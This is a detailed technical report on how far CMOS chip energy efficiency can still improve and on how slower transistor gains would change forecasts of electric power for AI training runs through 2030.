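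Better software can also get more from existing chips. Dally reports that software improvements made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests in two and a half years. Nvidia claims up to a fivefold improvement in four months on its newer systems, for work where users need quick answers. These gains raise the number of operations a data centre completes per joule, though not the chips' rated FLOP per joule. They are limited because a chip can't exceed its rated speed. If a hypothetical training run uses 40% of that speed, perfect software could make it at most 2.5 times as fast.

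### Can these replace gains from transistors?

Dally thinks that better number formats, sparsity and data movement can improve hardware efficiency another tenfold. He gave no date, but over ten years that would be 26% a year without any improvement in the manufacturing process. More efficient models could add another factor of 10 to 100. He has an interest in saying so, but he has also led the research behind several of the past gains.

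The estimates above add up to something similar.

| Source | Past factor in speed | Room left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32 | 2 for running models, 4 for training |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5 | 1.2 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Lower voltage | – | 2.3, with about three times the silicon |
| Stacked memory | – | 1.2 at full speed, more for text generation |

For running models, the factors multiply to about 13. Nobody will achieve all of these gains in full, so Dally's tenfold figure looks optimistic but not absurd.

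Most of that room disappears if the number format stays fixed and operations on zeros aren't counted. The remaining gains multiply to a factor of about 3.3 (1.2 × 2.3 × 1.2), and the largest of them requires companies to buy far more silicon. New ideas may add to the list, as tensor cores did in 2017, when few forecasters had included them. But nothing on the list now is comparable to the earlier gain from instructions, where a single design change removed an overhead twenty times as large as the useful work.

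EPRI's low scenario requires efficiency to improve by 33% a year. If transistors provide 10 to 15%, everything else has to provide 16 to 21%, or a factor of about 2 over the four years to 2030. That is within the factor of 3.3, and shorter formats for training would make it easier to achieve. Over ten years, the same rate amounts to a factor of 4 to 7, which would require shorter formats or something new. The fourth premise, that nothing else makes up the loss, therefore looks wrong for this decade but could well be right for the next.

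### The share that comes from transistors

The table gives each estimate as a share of the yearly gain in FLOP per joule, on a logarithmic scale. The third row uses the assumed 10% saving from the refined process.

| Comparison | Gain from transistors, per year | Total gain, per year | Transistors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X to B200, shrinking formats | 3–10% | 81% | 6–15% |
| K20X to H100, shrinking formats | 10–20% | 80% | 16–31% |
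| H100 to B200, FP16 | 5% | 15–26% | 23–38% |
| TSMC's nodes against Epoch AI's trend for leading chips | 10–15% | 40% | 28–42% |
| TSMC's nodes against Epoch AI's broad trend | 10–15% | 26% | 41–60% |

The first two shares are low because shorter formats and tensor cores greatly increased the total gain. The last share is high because the broad trend excludes tensor cores, and the upper end of its range also assumes TSMC's claims are accurate. For AI chips at a fixed number format, better transistors probably supply between a quarter and a half of the yearly gain. The best single estimate for leading chips is about a third.

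## Estimates of how efficient CMOS chips can become

If better transistors supply about a third of the yearly efficiency gain in leading AI chips, a forecast also has to consider how long they can keep doing so. Published estimates of how much more efficient ordinary CMOS can become range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 200 or more, mainly because they assume different limits on how low the voltage can go and how far wires and transistors can shrink. Parasitic capacitance strongly affects the lower estimates, while contact resistance matters only indirectly, by making low voltages and short gate pitches harder to use.

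### The cost of a reliable switch

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Erasure reduces the bit's possible states from two to one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states can't fall, so the surroundings must gain states by absorbing heat. At room temperature this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.003 attojoules. A state-of-the-art transistor uses 30 to 50 attojoules per switch, more than ten thousand times as much.

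An ordinary chip can't work at the limit, because heat occasionally pushes electrons over any barrier. The chance of such an error in one switching event is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the barrier. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip has about 5 × 10²⁶ switching events a year. Holding errors to one a year then requires a barrier of about 61 kT, or 0.25 attojoules. Mamaluy and colleagues use a floor of about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules, but add that neural networks tolerate some errors and could run below it.

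A transistor could in principle use about a hundredth of the energy it uses now, but a chip also has to charge wires and needs many switches for each operation.

### A model with two terms

The 200-fold figure comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They split the energy of one 4-bit operation into a transistor term and a wire term:

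E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy to switch one transistor, and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch is assumed to also charge one wire of length L, with capacitance C per unit length, to the supply voltage V.

| Input | Range | Middle (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 0.03–1 aJ | 0.17 aJ |
| N, switches per operation | 30–3,000 | 300 |
| C, wire capacitance | 0.2–2 pF/cm | 0.63 pF/cm |
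| L, wire length per switch | 12.5–190 nm | 49 nm |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1–0.6 V | 0.245 V |

The range for Q comes from earlier estimates of how small a reliable switch can be. The range for N is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers, which takes about 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch in any cycle, so the low end is 30. The high end allows for ten times as much circuitry and assumes that nearly all of it switches. As a check, the paper divides the H100's transistor count by its FP16 operations per clock cycle, which gives 148,000 transistors per operation. Even if only a third of the chip serves FP16, each operation still uses ten times as many transistors as a bare 16-bit multiplier should need.

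The paper's estimates for wire capacitance range from today's 2 picofarads per centimetre down to a tenth of that, although the paper says better insulators could improve it by a factor of 4 at most. It takes wire length as five times the gate pitch, which ranges from the roadmap's 38 nanometres for 2037 down to 2.5 nanometres, less than five repeating units of the silicon crystal.

Contact resistance, which the formula omits, rules out that lower end. A pitch of 2.5 nanometres would leave perhaps 1 nanometre for the contact. At a resistivity of 10⁻⁹ ohm-cm², a contact 1 nanometre square has a resistance of 100,000 ohms, a hundred times that of the 10-nanometre contact that was already a problem in the earlier examples.

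Ho and colleagues drew random values from all five ranges, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and allowed for unknown correlations between them. The middle of the resulting distribution is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of 5. Putting the middle value of each range into the formula gives 9.3 × 10¹⁵. The random draws give a lower result because one term is often much larger than the other and dominates the sum. In their summary, Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency can still improve by 50 to 1,000 times.

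The paper gives the range for the wire term alone as 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, but the inputs in the table give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The printed range comes from multiplying by V instead of V². The middle of the distribution fits V², so the error seems to affect only the printed range.

To compare the FP4 limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule with the H100's FP16 efficiency, they assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. An FP16 operation then takes 16 times the energy of an FP4 one, so the FP16 limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

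Based on the rated speeds of real chips, the conversion factor would be closer to 4 than to 16. The B200 can run FP4 directly, at about 9 × 10¹² operations per joule, and the same limit is about 520 times that. The remaining gain therefore depends on the number format as well as the chip. Applying the factor of 200 to a B200's FP4 rating would understate the model's estimate by more than half.

### The voltage behind the 200-fold figure

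The middle of the voltage range is about a quarter of a volt, roughly a third of what chips use now. Wire energy is proportional to V², so this lower voltage alone makes the wires eight times as efficient as at 0.7 volts. If the voltage were 0.5 volts and every other input took its middle value, total energy would be 2.6 times as high, and the efficiency gain would fall from 200-fold to roughly 80-fold. At 0.6 volts, the gain would be under 60-fold.

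Ho and colleagues review several estimates of the lowest voltage at which CMOS circuits can run. In theory a pair of CMOS transistors can still work at 36 millivolts, but at that voltage a switched-on transistor carries only about four times the current of a switched-off one. Studies of real circuits, including a 16-bit multiplier, found that energy per operation was lowest at about 0.2 volts. Below that, the circuit becomes so slow that the energy lost to leakage outweighs the energy saved by lowering the voltage. A more practical estimate is 0.5 volts, made up of 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to drive enough current. Nvidia's test chip worked at 0.46 volts, though at less than a tenth of its top speed.

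Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of the final model, citing a FinFET that leaks so little that 80 billion of them would waste about a hundredth of a watt. This is hard to reconcile with a supply of 0.25 volts. Transistors that leak so little have high threshold voltages, but a chip needs low thresholds to run at a reasonable speed on 0.25 volts, and low-threshold transistors leak far more.

Contact resistance makes low voltage harder to use, but the effect is strongest in the first steps down from 0.7 volts. In the earlier example, a 1,000-ohm contact took away an eighth of the gate voltage above the threshold. At 0.4 volts the transistor carries about a sixth as much current, so the contact takes away about 8 of the 100 millivolts above the threshold, or a twelfth. Close to the threshold, the channel conducts so badly that a poor contact hardly matters. Leakage and manufacturing variation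 set the lower limit on voltage, though contact resistance makes that limit harder to approach.

The transistor term also depends on voltage, although the formula doesn't show it. At 0.245 volts, a switching energy of 0.17 attojoules corresponds to a capacitance of 2.9 attofarads, while a gate today has about 64 attofarads. The middle case therefore requires gates with less than a twentieth of today's capacitance, but the roadmap's figures imply a reduction by a factor of about 1.5 over the 15 years to 2037.

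### The same model with the roadmap's numbers

A reader who trusts the roadmap more than the physical limits can put its endpoints into the same formula. That means 2 picofarads per centimetre, 190 nanometres of wire per switch, 0.6 volts and, for want of anything better, the middle value of 300 switches. Each wire then takes 13.7 attojoules and each operation 4.1 femtojoules:

(2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m) × (190 × 10⁻⁹ m) × 300 × (0.6 V)² = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ J

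The wires alone currently limit efficiency to about 11 times the H100's. Including today's transistors, which use 30 to 50 attojoules per switch, lowers the limit to 2 to 3 times the H100's.

| Case | Energy per FP4 operation | Compared with H100 (square rule) | Compared with B200 in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, middle of the distribution | 0.21 fJ | 207 | 520 |
| Roadmap wires, transistors free | 4.1 fJ | 11 | 27 |
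| Roadmap wires, today's transistors | 13–19 fJ | 2.3–3.4 | 6–8 |
| Roadmap wires, transistors twice as efficient | 9–12 fJ | 3.8–5.2 | 10–13 |

The last row assumes that transistors improve by a factor of 2.03, which Frank and Edwards calculated from the roadmap. The third row assumes that they stay at today's level for over a decade, which no one expects. That row also mixes voltages, because the figure of 30 to 50 attojoules is for a supply of about 0.7 volts. At 0.6 volts, the same transistors would use 23 to 37 attojoules, and the gain over the H100 would be 3 to 4 times.

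The number of switches per operation is even less certain. Every term is proportional to it, and its range covers a factor of 100. An energy of 55 to 74 attojoules for each transistor and its wire implies that the H100 makes about 600 to 800 switches per FP4-equivalent operation and the B200 about 1,500 to 2,000. A chip that needed only 100 would be three times as efficient as the table shows, with the same transistors.

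The wire length is also a rough estimate. Ho and colleagues got their ratio of five gate pitches by assuming that all of the H100's 700 watts go into charging wires at 1 volt, which gives a length of 240 nanometres per switch. At 0.7 volts, the length would be 490 nanometres. If the wires also use only half of the power, it falls to about 245 nanometres, so the two simplifications happen to cancel.

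Nvidia's hardware shows that the third row can't be an upper limit on efficiency. The company's test chip used 10.5 femtojoules per 4-bit operation at 0.46 volts, which scales to about 18 femtojoules at 0.6 volts, within the third row's range. Even allowing for the test's favorable conditions, the pessimistic case describes roughly what a bare arithmetic circuit can already do. It is useful mainly for showing how much of the 200-fold figure depends on departing from the roadmap.

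*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned earlier, makes a less accurate prediction that CMOS cannot go below about 100 femtojoules per operation. The B200 uses 111 femtojoules per FP4 operation, including memory, and the test chip uses a tenth of that. The predicted floor could therefore hold only for longer number formats.

None of these cases includes memory traffic. In the B200's energy budget, off-chip memory and links to other chips used 52 of the 222 femtojoules per multiply-add. With that part unchanged, the chip would become only about four times as efficient even if arithmetic and on-chip wires used no energy. A 200-fold gain would need similarly large reductions in data movement.

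### Sandia's factor of ten

Frank and Edwards estimated a far lower remaining gain, saying in a 2023 presentation that conventional CMOS was "only ~10×" from its ultimate limits. This figure is for the energy of each switching event, so savings from using fewer switches per operation would add to this gain.

Their reasoning starts with thermal noise. A transistor's channel needs a barrier of tens of kT to stay reliably off, and on the roadmap the energy of a single channel falls to about 30 kT by 2028. Frank and Edwards estimate that switching the output of a simple logic gate takes 30 to 40 times the energy of the channels inside it, because of parasitic capacitance in the gate and its wires, the other gates it drives, and transistors that designers have made larger for speed. The practical limit is therefore 30 to 40 times the thermal limit.

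Of all the estimates, this one gives the strongest reason to worry about parasitics. The overhead multiplies the thermal limit, so a rise in parasitic capacitance raises the lowest energy that conventional CMOS can reach. Thermodynamics does not fix the overhead at 30, so chipmakers could lower that minimum by using air gaps, shorter wires and lower-κ spacers.

The roadmap provides a factor of about 2 toward the factor of ten by 2037. Frank and Edwards think perhaps another factor of 4 is possible before thermal noise becomes a problem, for a total of about 8. Their conclusion gives a range of 2 to 12, depending on how far the voltage can fall. The upper end corresponds to lowering the voltage from 0.6 to 0.245 volts, which cuts energy by a factor of 6, and the roadmap's improvement doubles that to 12. By coincidence, 0.245 volts is also the middle of Ho and colleagues' range.

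Both models use the same voltage, and nearly all of the gap between 12 and 200 comes from capacitance. In Frank and Edwards's model, the output of a logic gate uses about 40 attojoules at 0.245 volts at the end of the roadmap. In the other model's middle case, a transistor and its wire use 0.36 attojoules. The two figures aren't directly comparable because one gate output drives several transistors, but they still differ by more than tenfold after allowing for that.

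The lower figure is the better guide for the 2030s because it starts from devices that companies plan to build. Ho and colleagues were trying to bound what the technology could achieve, regardless of who builds it or when. Their range is defensible for that purpose, but its middle is a poor forecast for that decade.

Frank and Edwards also calculate the effect of chips becoming denser faster than they become more efficient. If designers used all the transistors that the roadmap projects, at the projected clock speeds, throughput per unit of area would rise 14.6-fold by 2037, while energy per operation would only halve. A GPU that now gives off 700 watts would give off more than 5,000. Keeping the power constant would require slowing a 3.18-gigahertz clock to 440 megahertz. This would be less harmful to AI chips than it sounds, because their work can be spread over many slow circuits.

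### Plateaus, density and orders of magnitude

Estimates of CMOS efficiency often appear beside forecasts of other quantities, such as speed. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that GPU speed will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FP32 operations per second. The forecast uses data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, in which the number of cores alone explained about 94% of the variation in speed. The final model also includes process size. In this model, progress ends when process size reaches a limit between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres and the cores can't get any simpler.

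The forecast looks accurate so far for FP32. Without tensor cores, the H100 reaches 67 trillion operations per second and Blackwell chips reach 62 to 90 trillion, just short of the predicted plateau. But performance levelled off because Nvidia devoted chip area to tensor cores, which the forecast excludes. With tensor cores, the B200 performs about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second, already above the top of the forecast range. Anyone who had applied the plateau to AI chips would have been wrong within a few years.

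The model's size limit is also flawed because it treats a node's name as a length. IBM has already announced a "0.7-nanometre" process, whose name matches the smallest size the model allows, and imec's roadmap places its A7 node in 2033, but the transistors at those nodes will still be tens of nanometres across. Epoch AI did find that process size and the smallest dimension of a transistor had moved together in the past. It lists stacked chips and heat among the factors the model leaves out.

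The same work cites an analysis by Veedrac (2021), who argued from the industry's roadmaps that transistor density could probably still rise 20- to 100-fold. The higher figure depends on stacking layers of transistors without losing much to wiring and power delivery. Density can rise substantially without improving FLOP per joule much. For example, if a chip held 20 times as many transistors and each used half the energy, it would draw ten times the power at the same clock speed.

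Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) treats the 200-fold estimate as two orders of magnitude of further progress in chip technology. One problem is that it puts today's efficiency at about 10¹³ operations per joule, seven times the H100 figure used for the 200-fold estimate. That is about right for FP4 on a B200, for which the model would allow a gain closer to 500-fold, so rounding to two orders of magnitude matters little. The larger problem is that the essay calls the gain likely, whereas Ho and colleagues gave a 50% chance that progress would stop before reaching it.

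In the longer run, Forethought estimates that energy efficiency could improve by about six orders of magnitude before reaching the Landauer limit. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it must erase at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. But an ordinary multiplier erases information at nearly every gate, and each gate needs far more than the minimum energy to work reliably despite noise. Approaching the limit would require reversible computing methods, in which circuits keep their intermediate results and recover most of their energy. Improving current chip designs would therefore not achieve the full six orders of magnitude.

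### Does a wire have a minimum energy?

Ho and colleagues treat wire energy as limited only by capacitance and voltage. Jacob Cannell argued for a much higher minimum in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on whether computers can greatly outdo the human brain. His argument set off a long dispute, which matters for these estimates because wires use so much of a chip's energy.

Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about 1 nanometre long, roughly the quantum-mechanical wavelength of an electron. A bit passes from tile to tile, and each step must use enough energy to keep noise from corrupting it. At about one electronvolt per tile, this comes to 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre. At a tenth of a volt, it would be 10 femtojoules per millimetre. Real wires use about this much energy, which Cannell takes as evidence that they have little room to improve.

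Cannell is right that a reliable switch in a conventional chip needs far more energy than kT ln 2. A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objects that physics doesn't require a chip to dissipate the energy it uses to represent a bit. That is true, but ordinary CMOS does dissipate it. Cannell answered that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, and for those this part of his argument holds.

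The tile model is wrong because a metal wire doesn't copy a bit from one nanometre to the next. When a transistor raises the voltage at one end of a 10-micrometre wire, the rest follows within a few picoseconds, and the whole wire stores a single bit. Nothing is erased along the way, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to each nanometre. The reply illustrates the general point that data can move without using energy with the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which can carry its data any distance. One nanometre also isn't a natural unit for copper, because electrons in copper travel about 39 nanometres between collisions.

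Noise does set a minimum signal, but one that doesn't grow with length. The random thermal voltage on a wire of total capacitance C is about √(kT/C). A signal 20 times as large, which is a generous margin, therefore uses

C × (20√(kT/C))² = 400 kT ≈ 1.7 aJ

The capacitance cancels, so a long wire needs no more energy than a short one. A one-millimetre wire would carry a signal of about 3 millivolts and use roughly 1/60,000 of the energy of a full cycle at 0.7 volts.

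Cannell's figure matches real wires because of the voltage at which chips happen to run. The table compares this figure, which is proportional to voltage, with the ordinary CV² calculation for random data.

| Supply voltage | Cannell's tiles | CV², random data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 V | 100 fJ per bit per mm | 50 fJ |
| 0.7 V | 70 fJ | 25 fJ |
| 0.25 V | 25 fJ | 3 fJ |
| 0.1 V | 10 fJ | 0.5 fJ |

The two differ by a factor of 2 at 1 volt, which is close enough to look like confirmation, but by a factor of 20 at 0.1 volts. Measurements of charging capacitors support CV², so the floor that Cannell describes doesn't exist.

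His practical conclusion holds up better than his physics. A wire could carry a signal of 3 millivolts, but the transistor at its far end needs hundreds of millivolts to switch properly, because its current changes by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts. Designers use one voltage for both, so the transistor's requirement determines how much energy the wire uses. A tiny voltage converter at each gate would get around this, as would a switch that works at a few millivolts. Researchers have proposed devices of both kinds, including paired piezoelectric blocks and microscopic mechanical contacts, but none is close to working in billions of copies on a chip. Until one does, wires will become more energy efficient only as fast as supply voltage, capacitance and layout improve.

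Cannell concluded that GPUs were one to two orders of magnitude from their practical limits, and probably closer to one. His estimate is close to Frank and Edwards's, but the agreement is weak evidence because part of his reasoning relies on the tiles.

### Reversible computing

All the CMOS limits above apply to chips that turn each signal's energy into heat. Reversible computing avoids this in two ways at once.

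The first is logical. An ordinary AND gate outputs a 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. If the gate discards its inputs, it erases information and must dissipate at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. A reversible circuit can compute a result, copy it, and then run backwards to clear its intermediate values without erasing information.

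The other is electrical and uses a slowly ramped supply, as in the adiabatic circuits described at the start, which recovers most of the energy when it ramps down. Thermal noise still sets the minimum signal size, but the chip no longer has to turn all the signal's energy into heat each time.

Adiabatic circuits save energy by running more slowly. If the voltage ramp takes ten times as long, each operation loses a tenth as much energy, but doing the same work in the same time takes ten times as many circuits. Slowing down further eventually stops saving energy, because slower circuits leak for longer during each operation. Frank and Edwards calculate that for a given power and area, adiabatic CMOS could do up to about 100 times as much switching as the best conventional CMOS, or 400 times as much if both run at 0.245 volts. They did not count the extra gates that reversible logic needs. The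 power supply also has to produce the ramps efficiently. Frank's group at Sandia has patented a resonant circuit for this, which lost very little energy per cycle in simulation with a simple load.

Actual designs are far from those numbers. The adiabatic circuits that Łukowski and colleagues simulated improved efficiency by a factor of about five at most. Frank and Edwards list a matrix multiplier for AI among the next things to analyse.

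## How much the forecasts would change

The largest AI training runs of 2030 would need about a quarter more power than forecasters expect if the efficiency gains from better transistors halved now, and about 60% more if those gains stopped altogether. These increases are large, but other assumptions in the same forecasts could change the result by more.

### From efficiency to gigawatts

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast the peak power of the largest training runs with a simple formula:

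growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in run duration × growth in efficiency)

Training compute is the total number of operations in a run. A longer run spreads those operations over more days, so fewer chips have to work at once. In the white paper's example, compute grows by a factor of 4 a year, runs get 26% longer and chips get 40% more efficient:

4 / (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27

Power therefore more than doubles every year, close to the factor of 2.2 that Epoch AI measured from 2018 to 2025.

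For the forecast itself, compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year and efficiency by the 33 to 52% discussed earlier. Runs get only 10 to 20% longer each year. Many already last about 100 days, and a company that trains for much longer risks falling behind its competitors. Random draws from these ranges give power growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, with a middle value of 2.6. The trend line starts at about 80 megawatts in early 2025 and leads to 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. (xAI's Grok 3 had already used about 150 megawatts by then, so the starting point alone is uncertain by a factor of nearly 2.)

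### Halving the gains from transistors

In the low scenario, energy efficiency improves by 33% a year. If transistors supply a third of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the best single estimate for leading chips, they improve efficiency by a factor of 1.33^(1/3), or 10%, a year. This rate is at the bottom of the range that fits TSMC's recent claims.

Halving the yearly gain from transistors leaves about 5% a year, which matches the industry roadmap's projection up to 2037. Total efficiency then rises by 27% a year instead of 33%, and after five years the same computing takes 27% more power than it would have at the 33% rate. If transistors stop improving, total efficiency rises by 21% a year, and the same computing takes 61% more power after five years.

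For other cases, let s be the transistors' share of the gain, f the fraction of that share that disappears and n the number of years. Power then exceeds the original forecast by a factor of

1.33^(s × f × n)

| Transistors' share of the gain | Halved, 5 years | Lost, 5 years | Halved, 15 years | Lost, 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
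| 33% | 1.27 | 1.61 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 1.43 | 2.04 | 2.9 | 8.5 |

The bottom row is roughly what follows from taking TSMC's higher figure, 15% a year, at face value.

The unadjusted forecast in the fifteen-year columns is already doubtful, because at 33% a year efficiency would rise 72-fold, far more than the roadmap-based estimates allow for ordinary CMOS. EPRI and Epoch AI stop their forecasts at 2030 and point out that doubling power every year, a thousandfold increase per decade, can't last.

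All these cases assume smaller gains from transistors, whatever the cause. Parasitics alone would probably reduce the gains less. The contact simulations suggested that one traditional shrink might add up to about 7% to energy use if contact resistivity didn't improve. Suppose each new node brings an extra loss of that size, beyond what the trend already contains, and nodes arrive every three years. Efficiency would then rise by 30% a year instead of 33%, and power after five years would be 12% higher. This probably overstates the effect, because it applies the loss to memory and links as well, and because nodes now shrink less than they used to.

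The table also assumes that the slowdown starts immediately. Chips that train models in 2030 will use nodes that TSMC already produces or has announced, and TSMC promises close to its usual saving for A14, the last of them. If the gains halved starting in 2028, the extra power in 2030 would be 10% rather than 27%, and if they stopped that year, it would be 21%.

### Larger uncertainties in the same forecast

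The next table applies the formula to the forecast's own ranges. For compute, the range is the 90% confidence interval of the past trend.

| Change in assumption | Power of the largest runs after five years |
|---|---|
| Compute grows 4.9-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold | × 4.7 |
| Efficiency grows 33% a year instead of 52% | × 1.95 |
| Gains from transistors stop | × 1.6 |
| Runs lengthen by 10% a year instead of 20% | × 1.5 |
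| Gains from transistors halve | × 1.3 |

Whether developers switch to 8-bit training therefore matters more than whether transistors improve at all before 2030, and how fast companies choose to scale up matters far more than either.

Forecasts of total electricity use vary by similar amounts. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will take 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030. Its range for data-centre demand is 60% higher than in earlier EPRI scenarios because companies are building faster. That revision is as large as the effect of losing all gains from transistors for five years. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres worldwide will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, while the consultancy Gartner (2026) projects more than 1,200. Gartner's figure is about 26% higher, almost exactly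 the effect of halving the gains from transistors.

Even AI's present power use is uncertain. In 2025 EPRI and Epoch AI assumed that AI used 10 gigawatts worldwide. One of their methods had this growing by 64% a year, to about 16 gigawatts by the end of the year. Epoch AI later estimated that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. Some of those chips were presumably not yet installed in a data centre, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

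Efficiency gains in the largest data centres show no sign of slowing so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that efficiency rose by 43% a year, though the doubling times are rounded to whole months, so the increase could be from about 26% to 63%.

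### The chips' share of the power

The extra power worked out above applies to the chips, which use only about 40% of a data centre's total, as noted earlier. Epoch AI based that figure mainly on the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. Other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors and links, multiply the GPUs' power by 1.53. Network switches and other computing equipment multiply the result by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by 1.4:

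1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

The GPUs account for 41% of the total, the rest of the server for 22%, other computing equipment for 9%, and cooling and the building for 29%. Real sites differ because some cooling systems are twice as efficient as others.

If the GPUs needed 61% more power, the data centre would probably need between 35 and 61% more. The increase would be 35% if cooling and electrical losses grew in proportion to the equipment they serve and nothing else changed. It would probably be higher because the processors and switches are also chips, so slower progress in transistors would hold them back. Holding cooling and electrical losses fixed would give only 25%, which is too low because more heat needs more cooling. If the gains from transistors only halved, the same reasoning would give 15 to 27%.

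### More power or less compute

EPRI and Epoch AI themselves raise a more basic objection to all of these numbers. The formula holds training compute fixed and lets power adjust, but compute may depend on efficiency. A breakthrough in efficiency could lead companies to do more computing instead of using less power, especially if power limits them. Likewise, if efficiency improves less than expected, companies might train smaller models instead of using more power.

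The white paper defends the formula on the grounds that compute has grown steadily through many changes in the industry. It adds that larger runs need more training data and preliminary experiments, so companies can't immediately make full use of a sudden improvement in chips. This defence is reasonable when chips improve unexpectedly, but weaker when they improve less than expected, because a company needs no extra data to train a smaller model than it had planned.

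Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost and electrical power of leading AI supercomputers both doubled every year, while performance grew faster. This could have happened because budgets determined the size of a cluster and efficiency determined only how much computing it did, or because companies aimed for a certain amount of compute and bought whatever power it took.

If the gains from transistors stopped for five years, companies could at one extreme use 61% more power and do all the computing they had planned, or at the other use no extra power and do 38% less computing. If they split the shortfall evenly on a logarithmic scale, power would rise by 27% and computing would fall by 21%.

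They could also make the run longer. In the white paper, runs lengthen by 15% a year and reach 200 days by 2030. To keep its peak power unchanged, a run would have to last 254 days if the gains from transistors had halved, or 322 days if they had stopped. Both are shorter than 14 or 15 months. According to research the white paper cites, a run longer than that would be overtaken by one that started later on better hardware and software. But competitors might release a better model before the longer run finished.

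Using the chips more fully would also help. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 40% of their chips' rated speed. Raising that share from 35 to 44% would offset five years of halved gains, although EPRI and Epoch AI found no clear upward trend in that share.

### When money is the limit

The effect of a shortfall on AI progress depends on what limits the developer. If money is the limit, electricity's share of the cost matters most, and that share is small. In 2023, Ho and colleagues compared the $30,000 price of an H100 with the cost of running it at 700 watts for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity came to about $3,000, or 10% of the chip's price.

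A more recent model by Epoch AI covers a whole data centre, with one gigawatt of computing equipment running at 71% of capacity on average. Cooling and losses add 14% to its electricity use over the year, less than they add at peak. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill is

1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 h × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

The total annual cost, including the cost of capital, is about $8.5 billion, of which electricity makes up 7%. That share would be about 5% if the computing equipment lasted three years and about 8% if it lasted seven.

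If electricity makes up 7% of the cost of computing, using 61% more of it raises that cost by 4%. A developer with a fixed budget would then do 4% less computing, which amounts to a delay of eleven days when compute grows 4.2-fold a year.

This leaves out some costs, such as the bigger substations and extra cooling equipment that a data centre needs when it draws more power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the total cost of ownership. If all the other costs grew in proportion to power, total cost would rise by 24% and the developer would do 20% less computing. Both figures are upper limits, because the other costs include networking, land and staff, which would not grow as fast as power.

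The calculation also assumes that each chip can draw more power to reach its planned speed. Chipmakers have allowed this so far. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and it expects another fourfold increase by 2027. If cooling limits kept chips from drawing more power, less efficient chips would also be slower. The developer would then have to buy 61% more chips or do 38% less computing, even if electricity were cheap.

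### When power is the limit

A developer with a fixed supply of power loses far more, because its computing is proportional to FLOP per joule. After five years without gains from transistors, it would do 38% less computing than planned, and with halved gains, 21% less. At the forecast's growth in compute, those shortfalls would mean delays of four months and two months. EPRI and Epoch AI cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Counting this progress as well as the growth in compute roughly halves the delays.

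Such a developer also has the strongest reason to buy extra silicon and run it more slowly. Lowering the supply from 0.70 to about 0.62 volts would save enough switching energy to offset the halved case. By the delay formula used earlier, the circuits would then take about 18% longer, so the developer would need about 18% more of them. If servers are 60% of the cost, that adds about 11% to the total. The actual increase would be larger because of leakage and because memory and links would save no energy.

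Sources disagree on whether AI developers are short of power or money. Gartner states that power availability now constrains AI capacity. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports waits of two to four years for large transformers and nearly seven for gas turbines, and notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls AI a power-limited industry. The Information instead describes capital as the main bottleneck, and cites Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion.

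Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) seems to weaken the case that capital is the limit. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and describes sites that already have power as scarce. Lenders' willingness to lend could change quickly, though.

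High-bandwidth memory is also in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. A developer short of chips rather than power will accept worse efficiency. The formula describes this situation, in which compute is fixed and power adjusts.

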